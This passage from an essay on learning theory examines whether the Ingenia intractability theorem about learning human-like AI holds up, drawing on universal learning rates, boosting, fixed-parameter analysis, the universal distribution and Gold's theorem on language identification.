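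In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) describe a class of targets that shows how much this can help. The inputs are balls in an endless row of boxes, where box $k$ contains $k$ balls. The target marks some of the balls in one box and none in the others. If the learner must succeed on every input distribution, no fixed number $n$ of samples is enough, because the samples may all come from box $2n$, with every ball equally likely and the marks decided by coin flips. The no-free-lunch proof then applies.

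If the input distribution is known, the learner can find a point in the row beyond which the remaining boxes together have a probability below $\varepsilon$. Ignoring the marks in those boxes adds less than $\varepsilon$ to its error and leaves finitely many rules to consider. Benedek and Itai call such a list an $\varepsilon$-cover, meaning that every target in the class is within error $\varepsilon$ of some rule on it. A class is learnable under a given input distribution exactly when it has a finite cover for every $\varepsilon$. The learner can then choose the rule on the list that makes the fewest errors on the samples. Kulkarni (1989) identified this condition with finite metric entropy, which mathematicians had already studied in other contexts.

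Some classes have no finite cover, so no fixed number of samples is enough to learn them. For example, suppose each input is an endless string of random bits, and the target is the parity of some finite subset of those bits. Two different parities disagree half the time, so no rule can have an error below 1/4 on both. A cover with error below 1/4 would therefore need a separate rule for each of the infinitely many parities.

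Bousquet and colleagues relax the demand differently. In what they call universal learning, one learner must still succeed on every distribution that fits the class, but how fast it does so may depend on the distribution. If $R(n)$ is the rate at which the error should fall, the two standards are

$$\text{uniform:}\quad \exists L\ \exists C,c\ \forall D:\ \mathbb{E}[\text{error}]\le C\,R(cn)\ \text{ for all } n,$$

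$$\text{universal:}\quad \exists L\ \forall D\ \exists C,c:\ \mathbb{E}[\text{error}]\le C\,R(cn)\ \text{ for all } n,$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants. They argue that the second is closer to practice. The uniform standard lets the worst distribution change with the number of samples, whereas people who train a model usually keep the same source and collect more data from it.

The boxes are learnable at an exponential rate by this standard. A learner can predict that a ball has a mark if a marked copy of it has turned up in the samples. Only finitely many balls have marks, so if the rarest has probability $p$, the expected error after $n$ samples is at most $(1-p)^n$. After 100 samples, the expected error is about 0.003% if all the samples come from a box of ten equally likely marked balls, and 99.99% if the box holds a million.

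Their main theorem is that, apart from some trivial cases, every class of targets has one of three optimal rates: the error falls exponentially, in proportion to $1/n$, or so slowly that no rate can be guaranteed. The class of all rules has the third. These results assume that some rule in the class fits the data almost perfectly, which is unlikely for human behaviour, since people may respond differently to the same situation. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, remove this assumption and find four possible rates, again including arbitrarily slow ones.

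Benedek and Itai's condition and the universal rates concern the number of samples and put no limit on computing time. Some of Bousquet and colleagues' learners even rely on winning strategies for infinite games. These results therefore don't address the Ingenia theorem, which is about computing time.

But both approaches avoid the hard-coded learner by keeping many possibilities open. Kulkarni mentions that Benedek and Itai also stated a conjecture about learnability over a class of distributions, which could contain anything from one distribution to all of them. Useful claims about human behaviour need a class between these extremes. The natural choice is the set of distributions that an engineer cannot rule out before collecting data. To show that human behaviour is learnable, critics would have to find an efficient learner that succeeds on every distribution in such a class. Van Rooij's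 group would have to show that every efficient learner fails on at least one. The encrypted committees from Hirahara's proof cannot serve as an example of such a failure, because an engineer knows in advance that people don't behave like them.

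## How is the demand for success on every distribution defended?

Van Rooij's group gives several reasons in its 2024 paper for applying the theorem to human-like AI. Some of these, if sound, would justify requiring success on every distribution, though the group does not appear to have published a defence of the requirement itself. Older work on computation and cognition offers more reasons. The best general argument comes from the mathematical theory of randomness, and as far as I know nobody has used it in this dispute.

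### Inevitability and guarantees

Van Rooij and colleagues were writing against the claim that human-level AI is bound to arrive soon. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Building a human-like AI amounts to searching a space of possible programs for a suitable one.
2. A search is bound to succeed in practice only if somebody has a tractable procedure that provably finds the object whenever it exists.
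3. By the Ingenia theorem, no such procedure exists.

They conclude that the claim of inevitability is a logical contradiction. On this account, the requirement to succeed on every distribution comes from the word "inevitable", because a guarantee has to cover even the hardest case.

The second premise is too strong, because one can be sure of solving a particular case without having a method for every case. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes a cartoon from a 1979 textbook, in which an employee who cannot solve an NP-complete problem tells the boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists can't either. People used to conclude that they should give up on such problems. But good tools now solve or approximate many practical instances, including instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A delivery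 firm can reasonably expect to have a good route tomorrow, although nobody has a fast procedure that works on every map.

The argument refutes the claim that a mathematical guarantee covers every source of data, but not a forecast based on evidence about one source. And if the argument worked, it would show only that human-like AI is not inevitable, which is much weaker than the paper's claim that such AI is infeasible.

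The group's public statements have since become stronger. The 2024 paper discussed systems built within the next few decades. Van Rooij and Guest (2026) write in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Van Rooij says in Radboud University's press release about that article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, that AI systems can never be trained enough to reach human-level cognition.

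The theorem doesn't support such estimates of time. It rules out polynomial running times, but a running time can exceed every polynomial without being astronomical at the sizes people care about. For example, $n^{\log\log n}$ eventually outgrows every polynomial, but with logarithms to base 2 it is only about nine billion steps for $n=1{,}000$. An astronomical lower bound would need a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a calculation of how much the reduction enlarges the original problem. That hypothesis is now in doubt. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, both Anthropic and OpenAI claim to have disproved it, and Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed it, are helping to organize an independent review.

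### An unlimited range of situations

A second defence appeals to the range of human cognition. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent has left the room angrily, and later uses the episode in a novel. A chess program has a fixed board and fixed rules, but a person can face arbitrary new problems in an unbounded set of situations. A defender could say that with any restriction on the distribution, a proof would no longer be about human cognition but about something more like chess.

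This argument confuses a wide range of situations with a wide range of distributions. The chess game, the quarrel and the novel all belong to the single distribution $D_{\text{human}}$, and a learner that succeeded on it would return a program that could handle all three. To get a different distribution, we could keep the same situations and change the correct responses, so that the right answer to "Have you eaten?" depended on the parity of a secret subset of the letters in the conversation so far. The theorem requires the learner to succeed on that distribution too, but behaving like a person doesn't require that ability.

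People can't succeed on every distribution either. Van Rooij (2026), in *Computational complexity for hype immunity*, says that if cognition is computation, then cognitive functions are a subset of the tractable functions. Human learning is then tractable too, and the theorem applies to people as well as machines. For every person there is some distribution on which a short program would be right but which that person cannot learn within the theorem's limits. If domain-generality meant succeeding on every distribution, humans would not be domain-general. They must have some weaker ability, perhaps to handle the kinds of new problems that tend to arise in their world.

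Van Rooij and Guest concede in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks, and deny only that they can do so in a domain-general way. They could explain the difference by saying that such tasks have small, bounded inputs, to which an asymptotic theorem doesn't apply. That would cover some laboratory tasks, but a narrow task can still have inputs of any length, like judging whether an image is bright or dark. If a learner succeeds on such a task, the reason must be some property of its data, and then we need to ask whether human behaviour as a whole also has such helpful properties.

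### Does the low bar compensate?

Guerzhoy replied to the lower-bound argument that the formal problem is harder than the real one in one respect, because it demands success on every distribution. A defender might answer that the concessions to Dr. Ingenia, above all the very low standard of success, outweigh this added difficulty.

But the concessions leave out a real engineer's ability to choose a question and put it to a person. Dr. Ingenia receives random samples. Choosing questions can make learning much easier. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner that sees random samples and can also ask about inputs it chooses can efficiently learn any finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time). Kearns and Valiant later showed that this is infeasible from random samples alone, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

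Being right 51% of the time is not much easier than being right 99% of the time if the learner has to do it on every distribution. Robert Schapire proved this in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990). He showed that a technique now called boosting can turn an efficient learner that slightly beats chance on every distribution into an efficient learner that is almost always right on every distribution.

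Suppose there are two possible labels, and that a learner always returns a program that is right 60% of the time, whatever the distribution. Schapire's method uses it three times:

1. Train a first program on samples from $D$.
2. Toss a coin before collecting each new sample. On heads, draw from $D$ until the first program gets one right, and on tails, until it gets one wrong. Train a second program on the samples collected this way. The first program is right on only half of them, so a second program that is right on 60% must have picked up something new.
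3. Train a third program on samples about which the first two disagree.
4. To label a new input, take a majority vote of the three.

If each program has an error of at most $\beta$ on the distribution it was trained on, the vote has an error on $D$ of at most

$$3\beta^2-2\beta^3.$$

An error of 40% becomes 35.2%. We can then treat this procedure as a better learner and apply the method to it again. After six rounds the error is about 0.24%, and the final program combines $3^6=729$ of the original programs.

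The second and third steps create new distributions, on which the learner has to beat chance again. The correct labels stay the same, so a short program that is perfect on $D$ is also perfect on the new distributions. But these distributions put more weight on examples that the earlier programs got wrong, and the learner is guaranteed to beat chance on them only because we assumed that it succeeds on every distribution.

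Boosting can fail if the weak learner doesn't succeed on every distribution. Suppose 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions have obvious answers and a pseudorandom function decides the rest. A program that gets the obvious ones right and guesses the others is 60% accurate. Boosting then trains a third program on the questions where the first two disagree. If the first two both get the obvious questions right, the third learns only from pseudorandom answers and can't beat chance. The accuracy stays at 60%, and no efficient learner can improve it noticeably.

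So the low bar makes the learner's task only a little easier if it must succeed on every distribution. (The argument above is for two labels, but all the instances that the Ingenia proof uses also have two labels.) It makes the task much easier if the learner only has to succeed on human behaviour. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of ten characters, each a letter or a space. There are about $2\times10^{14}$ such replies. Even if a million of them were acceptable in each situation, a random reply would be acceptable only about once in 200 million tries. If the reply "not really" is acceptable in one situation out of a hundred, a program that always prints it beats chance by almost one percentage point. This program satisfies the definition of AI-by-Learning as long as the share of situations where its reply is acceptable does not shrink too fast as situations get longer.

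Nobody would call this program human-like. A defender could exclude it by counting only a few carefully balanced replies as possible behaviours, but the published definition doesn't include that condition. For human data alone, a one-line program seems to meet the standard that Dr. Ingenia was supposed to be unable to meet.

### What the size limit changes

Boosting produces long programs, and AI-by-Learning limits the length of the returned program to $K$. A vote of 729 programs, each of length $K$, is far over the limit. The number grows quickly as the original advantage shrinks. AdaBoost, a later boosting algorithm by Yoav Freund and Schapire, needs at most about

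$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2\gamma^2}$$

programs to bring the error on the training samples down to $\varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the advantage over chance. If $\gamma$ is one percentage point and the target is 1% error, that is about 23,000 programs. (A low error on the training samples carries over to new inputs if there are enough samples.)

Weak and near-perfect learning are therefore equivalent only if the boosted learner may return a longer program. Under a strict length limit, requiring only weak learning makes the learner's task easier. If it is hard to find a *perfect* program of length $K$, boosting doesn't show that it is also hard to find a slightly useful one of the same length. Hirahara had to prove separately that in the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip.

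But Dr. Ingenia is allowed to raise $K$ by using more memory. If the advantage is $1/n^2$, boosting to 1% error takes about $2.3n^4$ programs, and so that many times the memory. Complexity theorists usually accept a polynomial increase like this. But Hirahara's instances would then no longer be hard, because they are hard only for programs no longer than about one input. A defender can therefore keep the low bar as a concession by insisting on a strict $K$, but that is a strange limit to place on a program meant to imitate a person.

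### Learning in pieces

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers can't make learning all of cognition tractable by learning language, planning and perception separately and then combining them. If learning each piece and combining the pieces were both tractable, the two steps together would be a tractable way to learn the whole, which contradicts the theorem. So at least one of the steps must be intractable. They add that capacities such as language and reasoning are already domain-general, so the theorem applies to each on its own.

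The inference is valid, but it shows only that no method of learning and combining pieces works on every distribution. Whether such a method works on human behaviour depends on how the pieces fit together.

The encrypted committees have no useful intermediate pieces to combine, because the keys don't help until they cover every committee. At the other extreme, suppose every situation is either a chess position or a recipe with a missing ingredient. If one program handles chess and another handles recipes, a few lines of code can combine them by checking which kind of situation has come up. Human behaviour probably falls in between. Using a quarrel over chess in a novel takes more than switching between two programs, but it isn't clear that learning the connection is intractable.

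### Which parameter is small?

Cognitive scientists demanded worst-case tractability of their theories before anyone applied the demand to AI engineering. Van Rooij's *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) uses it to test theories of the mind. If a theory describes a human capacity as a function that no tractable algorithm computes, the theory must be wrong. *Cognition and Intractability*, a 2019 book by van Rooij, Mark Blokpoel, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham, teaches the method at length.

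One objection to requiring success on every distribution is that the mind may only need to be fast on average. The usual reply is that an average requires a distribution over situations, and theories of cognition seldom specify one. Another objection is that the mind may use heuristics, which are shortcuts that often work. The reply is that a heuristic whose answers differ from those of the theory's function computes a different function, and if people use that heuristic, the theory should describe that function instead.

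Both replies seem reasonable as advice to people who write theories, but they support the critics when applied to AI-by-Learning. A learner that does well on human data and badly on encrypted committees computes a different function from the one in the definition. The reply about heuristics then implies that we should describe the function engineers actually need and ask whether that function is tractable. The reply about averages likewise suggests specifying the distribution.

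Van Rooij's approach offers a way to make such a restriction precise, called fixed-parameter analysis. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter $p$ if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(p)\cdot n^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $f$ may grow as fast as it likes but depends only on $p$. The exponential growth is then harmless if $p$ is small, however large the input is.

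The problem behind Hirahara's construction, finding a small group with at least one member from every committee, is a good example. Suppose every committee has two members and the group may have at most $p$ people. An algorithm can start with any committee, say Ana and Ben. The group must include Ana or Ben, so the algorithm tries both options, in each case crossing off the committees that the chosen person belongs to. It then repeats this with any remaining committee. After $p$ choices there are at most $2^p$ branches. With $p=10$ and a million committees, this takes about a billion steps, which is easy for a computer. Trying every group of ten out of 10,000 people would mean checking about $3\times10^{33}$ groups.

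If committees can be of any size, this method no longer works, because a committee of 500 members creates 500 branches at once. Complexity theorists have good evidence that no other method makes the general problem fixed-parameter tractable for $p$ alone. Someone who appeals to structure therefore has to name the parameter, prove that the problem is tractable when that parameter is small, and show that it is small in practice, rather than just observe that real groups tend to be small.

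AI-by-Learning shows why the last step matters. If every allowed program runs within a fixed polynomial time bound, a learner can try all programs of length up to $K$ and keep the one that best fits the samples. The search time is about $2^K$ times a polynomial in $n$, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $K$. But this is useless for human-like AI, because any program that behaves like a person is surely at least thousands of bits long.

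The best defence from cognitive science is to demand that critics say which structure in human behaviour makes it feasible to learn. Critics who want to show that learning is feasible should have to meet this demand, since "human behaviour is structured" is too vague to explain why it would be. It's less clear that they must meet it if they only want to reject the theorem as evidence, because showing that an argument fails doesn't require showing that its conclusion is false.

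The 2008 article argued that equating tractability with polynomial time may be too restrictive, because it could lead scientists to discard true theories, and it proposed fixed-parameter tractability instead. The Ingenia theorem in the 2024 paper uses the polynomial standard. By the 2008 standard, the theorem therefore leaves open whether the problem is tractable when some parameter that is small in human data is taken into account. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that a cognitive scientist with an intractable theory looks for the smallest revision that makes it tractable and keeps its main motivation.

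A defender could answer that the two cases differ. We know that people can think, so an intractable theory of thinking must be mistaken, but we don't know that engineers will succeed, so their task may really be as intractable as AI-by-Learning. I think this is right, and it explains why the theorem doesn't force anyone to revise the definition. But it gives no reason to believe that the definition matches the engineers' task.

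### The universal distribution

The strongest general argument for worst-case analysis is a theorem in Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's 1992 paper *Average Case Complexity Under the Universal Distribution Equals Worst-Case Complexity*. If inputs follow the universal distribution, which is natural-looking, then the average running time of any algorithm that always halts equals its worst-case running time, up to a constant factor.

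The universal distribution favours simple inputs. If $\ell(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$, then the probability of $x$ is roughly

$$\mathbf m(x)\approx 2^{-\ell(x)}.$$

A string of a million zeros has a short program, so it is far more probable than a million coin flips, which almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor. The distribution also has a remarkable property. For every computable distribution $P$ there is a constant $c_P$ such that

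$$P(x)\le 2^{c_P}\,\mathbf m(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

So whatever computable process produces the data, the universal distribution underestimates an input's probability by at most a constant factor. Someone who knows only that the source is computable could reasonably use this distribution as a first guess.

The proof of Li and Vitányi's theorem uses a program that runs a given algorithm on every input of length $n$ and prints the one that took longest. Apart from the number $n$, this program has a fixed length $c$. The slowest input therefore has a short description, and it has at least about a $2^{-c}$ share of the total probability of inputs of length $n$. If the algorithm takes $T(n)$ steps on that input, its average running time on inputs of length $n$ is at least about $2^{-c}\,T(n)$.

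The sorting algorithm Quicksort is an example. A simple version picks the first item in a list, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each part in the same way. On a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons. If the list is already sorted, every split is as uneven as possible, and the algorithm makes about 500 billion. Sorted lists are extremely rare among random ones, but they are simple, so the universal distribution gives them a substantial share of the probability. They are also common in real life, so the theorem matters in practice. If one list in a thousand is already sorted, those lists raise the average by about 500 million comparisons.

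A similar argument works for learning. Suppose that an efficient learner fails on at least one data distribution at each size $n$. An exhaustive search can find such a distribution, and the program for that search has a fixed length apart from $n$. If we draw the learner's data source from the universal distribution, this bad source comes up with a probability that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. A defender could then argue that human behaviour comes from some computable source, and that before we study it we should regard simpler sources as more probable. On that assumption, the defender would say, average performance is hardly better than worst-case performance, so a distribution-free hardness proof is what we need.

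One of three problems with this argument is the size of the constant. The program that finds the bad source has to contain the learner's code, so even if the learner takes only 1,000 bits to write down, the share this argument guarantees the bad source is at most about $2^{-1000}$. The guaranteed failures can therefore be too rare to matter. The optimistic argument from universal search had the same weakness.

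The inequality between $P$ and $\mathbf m$ also works in only one direction. An algorithm that is fast on average under $\mathbf m$ is also fast on average under every computable $P$, because $P$ can't give the slow inputs much more weight than $\mathbf m$ does. But an algorithm that is slow under $\mathbf m$ may still be fast under $P$, since $P$ may give the slow inputs no weight at all. For example, quicksort is slow on average under the universal distribution, but fast on a particular company's lists if those always arrive shuffled. So we may be able to use the theorem to predict what will happen before we know anything about the source, but we can't use it to show that a source we have already observed is hard.

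The most serious problem is computing time. The worst input has a short description, but the program in the proof finds it by exhaustive search, which for $n$-bit inputs means running the algorithm $2^n$ times. The universal distribution ignores this time because it weights programs only by length, whereas a brain has to produce its behaviour within seconds. Some bad inputs, such as sorted lists, can be found quickly, so fast sources can produce them too. The proof doesn't show that a bad input can always be found quickly. If it did, it would also settle the open question of whether problems that are hard in the worst case are hard on average under samplable distributions.

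Human data resemble the universal distribution in one respect, which is that people often produce things with short descriptions, such as repeated phrases and lists in alphabetical order. But the theorem relies on inputs that have short descriptions and may also take an enormous computation to find. There seems to be no reason to expect many of those in a record of what people say and do.

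## Did Gold's theorem on language learning raise the same dispute?

Cognitive scientists had a similar dispute about a worst-case proof long before the Ingenia theorem. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can work out the right language from example sentences alone if the range of possible languages is too wide. Many researchers took this as evidence that children are born knowing something about grammar. Critics answered, much as Guerzhoy does, that the proof relies on sequences of sentences no child hears.

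### Identification in the limit

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, its grammatical sentences. The learner knows which languages are possible and hears sentences from one of them, one at a time. After each sentence it guesses the language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. A text for a language is any infinite sequence of its sentences that includes each one at least once, in any order and with any repetitions. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, on every text for that language, its guess is right from some point on and never changes.

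Gold's theorem states that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. If the class contained only the finite languages, a learner could succeed by always guessing the set of sentences it has heard so far.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that the proof needs only a chain of growing languages and one language that combines them all. Let $L_n$ contain the strings a, aa, aaa and so on up to length $n$, and let $L_\infty$ contain every string of a's. An adversary can then defeat any learner as follows:

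1. Show "a" over and over until the learner guesses $L_1$.
2. Show "aa" over and over until the learner guesses $L_2$.
3. Continue in the same way with each longer string.

If the learner never guesses $L_n$ at stage $n$, the adversary repeats that stage's string forever. The sequence is then a text for $L_n$, and the learner fails on it. If the learner eventually guesses $L_n$ at every stage $n$, the sequence includes every string of a's, so it is a text for $L_\infty$. The learner fails on this text too, because it changes its guess infinitely often.

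As in the Ingenia theorem, which case defeats a learner depends on the learner, and any single language is trivial to learn. Johnson therefore corrects Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, who wrote that relative clauses may make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense. The difficulty depends on how the languages in a class relate to one another, not on how complex each one is.

### The argument for innate grammar

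Johnson reconstructs the argument that many people drew from the theorem. Children learn their native language, apparently without negative evidence, which is information that some string is *not* a sentence. If they could consider any language, their class of hypotheses would include a chain like the one above, and they could not learn. So something must limit the languages they consider. They need this limit before they have learned much, so it must be innate.

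The philosopher Jesse Prinz answered that children may get negative evidence indirectly, by predicting what people will say and treating a failed prediction as a sign that a rule is wrong. Johnson replied that the theorem covers every learner, including one that does this. If the learner gives up $L_\infty$ because it hasn't heard any long strings, the adversary can then produce one. The same reply works against any general preference, such as one for simpler grammars.

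Johnson also rejects the argument, but because it uses "learnable" in two senses. A class is identifiable if some learner eventually settles on the right language on every text, however long that takes. It is acquirable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, picks up the language or something close to it between the ages of one and five. Neither implies the other. Identification sets no time limit, so an identifiable class may take far more data than a child needs, which one estimate puts at about 4.3 million sentences. Children may also be able to acquire a class that is not identifiable, because identification requires success even on a text that begins with a billion repetitions of the same word.

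If the argument is about identification, it needs the premise that natural languages are identifiable, which children's success in learning them doesn't establish. If it is about acquisition, children's success is relevant, but Gold's theorem doesn't show that acquisition without innate limits is impossible. Guerzhoy's dilemma about the two meanings of $D$ has the same form. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but isn't a problem for people who make calculators.

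### What random sentences add

This objection removes the support for innate grammar without showing that learning is possible. *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (Horning, 1969) showed that context-free grammars, a standard class in linguistics and computing, can be learned when sentences are drawn at random from the grammar instead of chosen by an adversary. Each rule of the grammar has a probability, and the learner uses Bayes' theorem to weigh the possible grammars. Horning noted that this setup differs from Gold's in both how the learner receives sentences and what counts as success.

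Random draws help because a missing string becomes evidence that the language excludes it. Suppose the language contains either all strings or only those of even length. An adversary presenting the larger language can withhold the odd-length strings for arbitrarily long. But if each string is drawn independently at random, with a one-half chance of having odd length, the chance that the first 20 all have even length is about one in a million.

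In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, Kapur and Bilardi (1992) describe a simple learner that needs only a way to calculate a lower bound on how often each string occurs in each language, not the exact probabilities. If "aa" makes up at least 0.1% of the sentences in any language that contains it, the chance that such a language produces 10,000 sentences without "aa" is less than 1 in 20,000.

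Without an assumption of this kind, the adversary can choose the distribution instead of the order. Suppose a learner settles on $L_1$ after hearing "a" 1,000 times. The adversary can give all longer strings a combined probability of one in a million, so the learner has only about a 0.1% chance of hearing any of them in the first 1,000 sentences. Almost all of that millionth can go to "aa", with far less for longer strings, and so on along the chain. At every stage, the learner has probably settled on a language that is too small.

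Dana Angluin analysed both situations in 1988. Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, quotes her conclusion that under arbitrary distributions "stochastic input gives no greater power than the ability to flip coins". Kapur and Bilardi, in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, show that a learner that must succeed with probability above 1/2 on every distribution can learn only the families that are learnable from all texts.

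Angluin's positive result concerns a list of distributions fixed in advance. A program can go through the list and calculate the probabilities to any accuracy required. The learner can therefore be designed for that list, and an adversary can no longer construct a distribution to make the learner fail. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) gives a similar result for a broad class of computable distributions. It relies on the fact that observed frequencies approach the true probabilities as the sample grows.

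So adding probability alone doesn't make learning possible, and Heinz criticizes several well-known authors for writing as if it did. Gold had also proved, without using probabilities, that learning is possible from texts generated by a program whose loops all have limits set in advance. A learner can list all such programs and guess the first one that matches everything heard so far. Heinz concludes that the range of permitted presentations matters more than statistics. But Johnson explains in an appendix that Gold's positive result holds only if the learner may answer with a program that lists the sentences of the language. If the answer has to be a test for whether a given string is a sentence, learning is again impossible.

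Later critics of Gold built on the positive results. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi let the probability of each sentence depend on the sentences before it, which is more realistic than independent draws. They assumed only that some computable process generates the whole sequence. Their ideal learner favours simple explanations, and its prediction error tends to zero. Heinz objects that no computer could run this learner, and that uncomputable learners can also learn far more in Gold's setting if the texts are computable.

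Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argued in 2011 that the main fault of Gold's model is that it requires the learner to succeed on every presentation, since a hostile teacher could repeat one string indefinitely. They preferred probabilistic models but acknowledged that choosing the right set of distributions matters as much in those models as choosing the right presentations does in Gold's.

These positive results address Gold's theorem, which puts no limit on computing time. The learners for the widest classes essentially search through lists of grammars, and Heinz notes that they aren't feasible. The results therefore don't directly counter the Ingenia theorem.

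### Where the restriction comes from

Gold suggested three ways to reconcile the theorem with the fact that children learn language. Natural languages may form a much smaller class than linguists' models allow, children may receive negative evidence that nobody has noticed, or the texts they hear may be restricted. Heinz finds plenty of evidence for a small class, some for unnoticed negative evidence, and virtually none for restricted texts.

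Some classes of languages can be learned even when an adversary chooses the order of the examples. One such class consists of languages that each contain the positive multiples of some number $k$. A learner can guess that $k$ is the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has heard. The guess is right by the time $k$ itself turns up, and it stays right. This class is infinite, but it contains no finite languages, so Gold's theorem doesn't apply. Heinz lists many other classes with efficient learners, some of which resemble patterns in natural language.

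A defender of innate grammar can reply that the learner in this example succeeds because it knows in advance that the answer is a set of multiples, and that "innate grammar" means a restriction like this on human languages. That seems a fair reply to anyone who restricts the class and claims to have assumed nothing. But Johnson points out that Gold's theorem contains no concept of innateness, so it can't show that a restriction is inborn. Angluin's requirement that the probabilities be computable is also much too general to count as knowledge of grammar.

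The restriction has to be tighter if learning must also be fast. Heinz describes a consensus that feasible learning requires a restricted and structured set of hypotheses. An engineer can build such a set into a learner whether or not children are born with one.

### Generating sentences instead of naming the language

The critics above changed the source of the sentences, whereas *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's adversary and changes the task. After each sentence it sees, the learner only has to produce a new sentence of the unknown language $K$. It succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on.

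They require every language to be infinite, since otherwise the learner would run out of new sentences. This excludes the finite languages in Gold's theorem, but identification can still be impossible. One of their examples is the class of all infinite arithmetic progressions, including those that extend in both directions. No learner can identify every progression in this class in the limit, but generating new members is easy. If 5 and 8 belong to the progression, so do 11, 14 and 17, because its step must divide 3.

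Their main theorem is that a single algorithm can generate in the limit from any countable list of languages. The obvious method is to trust the first language on the list that contains everything heard so far. It fails if that language is larger than $K$, because no sentence of $K$ will ever contradict it. At step $t$, their method instead works roughly as follows:

1. Take the first $t$ languages on the list and drop any that lacks a sentence heard so far.
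2. Of the others, keep each one that is contained in every earlier language still in play.
3. Output a new sentence from the last language kept.

Suppose the list begins with all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. The adversary has chosen the even numbers and has shown 4, 8, 16 and 20. These examples rule out the multiples of 3, and the other three languages pass the containment test. The algorithm picks a multiple of 4, such as 12, which is a valid answer. The obvious method would still use the set of all positive whole numbers and might answer 7, which is odd.

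In general, any language ahead of $K$ that lacks one of its sentences drops out once the adversary shows that sentence. From then on $K$ passes the containment test, and so any later language that passes is contained in $K$. The outputs are then always valid, although the algorithm can never tell that it has reached this point. (A program can't compare two infinite languages directly, so the full algorithm compares larger and larger finite parts of them.)

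AI-by-Learning also requires only acceptable behaviour. But the algorithm in this theorem has unlimited computing time, so the theorem doesn't contradict the Ingenia theorem either.

The number of sentences the generation algorithm needs may depend on the order in which they arrive. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju proved in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that no algorithm can remove this dependence for every countable list of languages if it can only check whether a given string belongs to a given language. The method above also stores every sentence it receives, so its memory must grow without limit. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies generation with limited memory.

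The algorithm may also lose breadth, drawing its sentences from ever smaller parts of $K$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. The program that answers every situation with "not really" is an extreme case. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines the trade-off between this narrowness and hallucination, meaning invalid output. Full breadth is impossible in general, because if the set of sentences a generator could produce eventually matched $K$ exactly, we could find that set on the list and identify $K$.

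A similar argument applies to checking a generator's output, the subject of *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). Suppose a detector is given only sentences of $K$ and can eventually tell, for each language on the list, whether all its sentences belong to $K$. A learner could then guess the first language that contains every sentence shown so far and that the detector currently accepts. The detector would eventually reject any language with sentences outside $K$, and the adversary would eventually show a sentence missing from any language smaller than $K$. The learner would therefore settle on $K$, which Gold's theorem rules out for many classes. Examples labelled as invalid would remove this obstacle, because the learner could then guess the first language that fits all the labels.

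## What becomes learnable when the inputs are known to be well behaved?

Restricting the source of the sentences made learning possible in Gold's setting, though often only for learners too slow to run. For rules about bits and numbers, theorists have found restrictions that also save computing time. The two standard ones are uniform inputs, where every string of $n$ bits is equally likely, and Gaussian inputs, where each input is a list of $n$ independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. The learner still doesn't know the target in either case.

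Two kinds of target come up repeatedly, DNF formulas and halfspaces. A DNF formula is like the three-list rule from the map-colouring proof, except that it may have any number of lists, and a list may also require some bits to be zeros. A halfspace multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2023) report the first two comparisons below in *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition*, and Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) report the other two in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*. "Noisy" means an adversary may have changed some of the labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error allowed.

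| Target | Any input distribution | Uniform or Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DNF formula of polynomial size | fastest known learner takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps | about $n^{\log n}$ steps (uniform) |
| Many halfspaces that must all output "yes" | no efficient learner, under cryptographic assumptions | $n$ to a power of $\log n$ steps (uniform) |
| One halfspace, noisy | every known learner takes about $2^n$ steps or more | about $n^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ steps (Gaussian) |
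| Convex region, noisy | no finite number of samples is enough | about $n^{\sqrt n/\varepsilon^4}$ steps (Gaussian) |

For DNF formulas, the entry for arbitrary distributions describes the fastest learner known so far, and somebody may find a faster one. The gap is widest for convex regions, which no amount of data is enough to learn under arbitrary distributions but which can be learned, slowly, when the inputs are known to be well behaved.

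Such gaps are possible because many hardness proofs embed a hard problem in the input distribution, as Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*. The map-colouring proof does this with its table of countries and borders. A proof can't encode such a table in uniform inputs, though a complicated enough target can still be hard to learn.

### Shallow circuits and the low-degree algorithm

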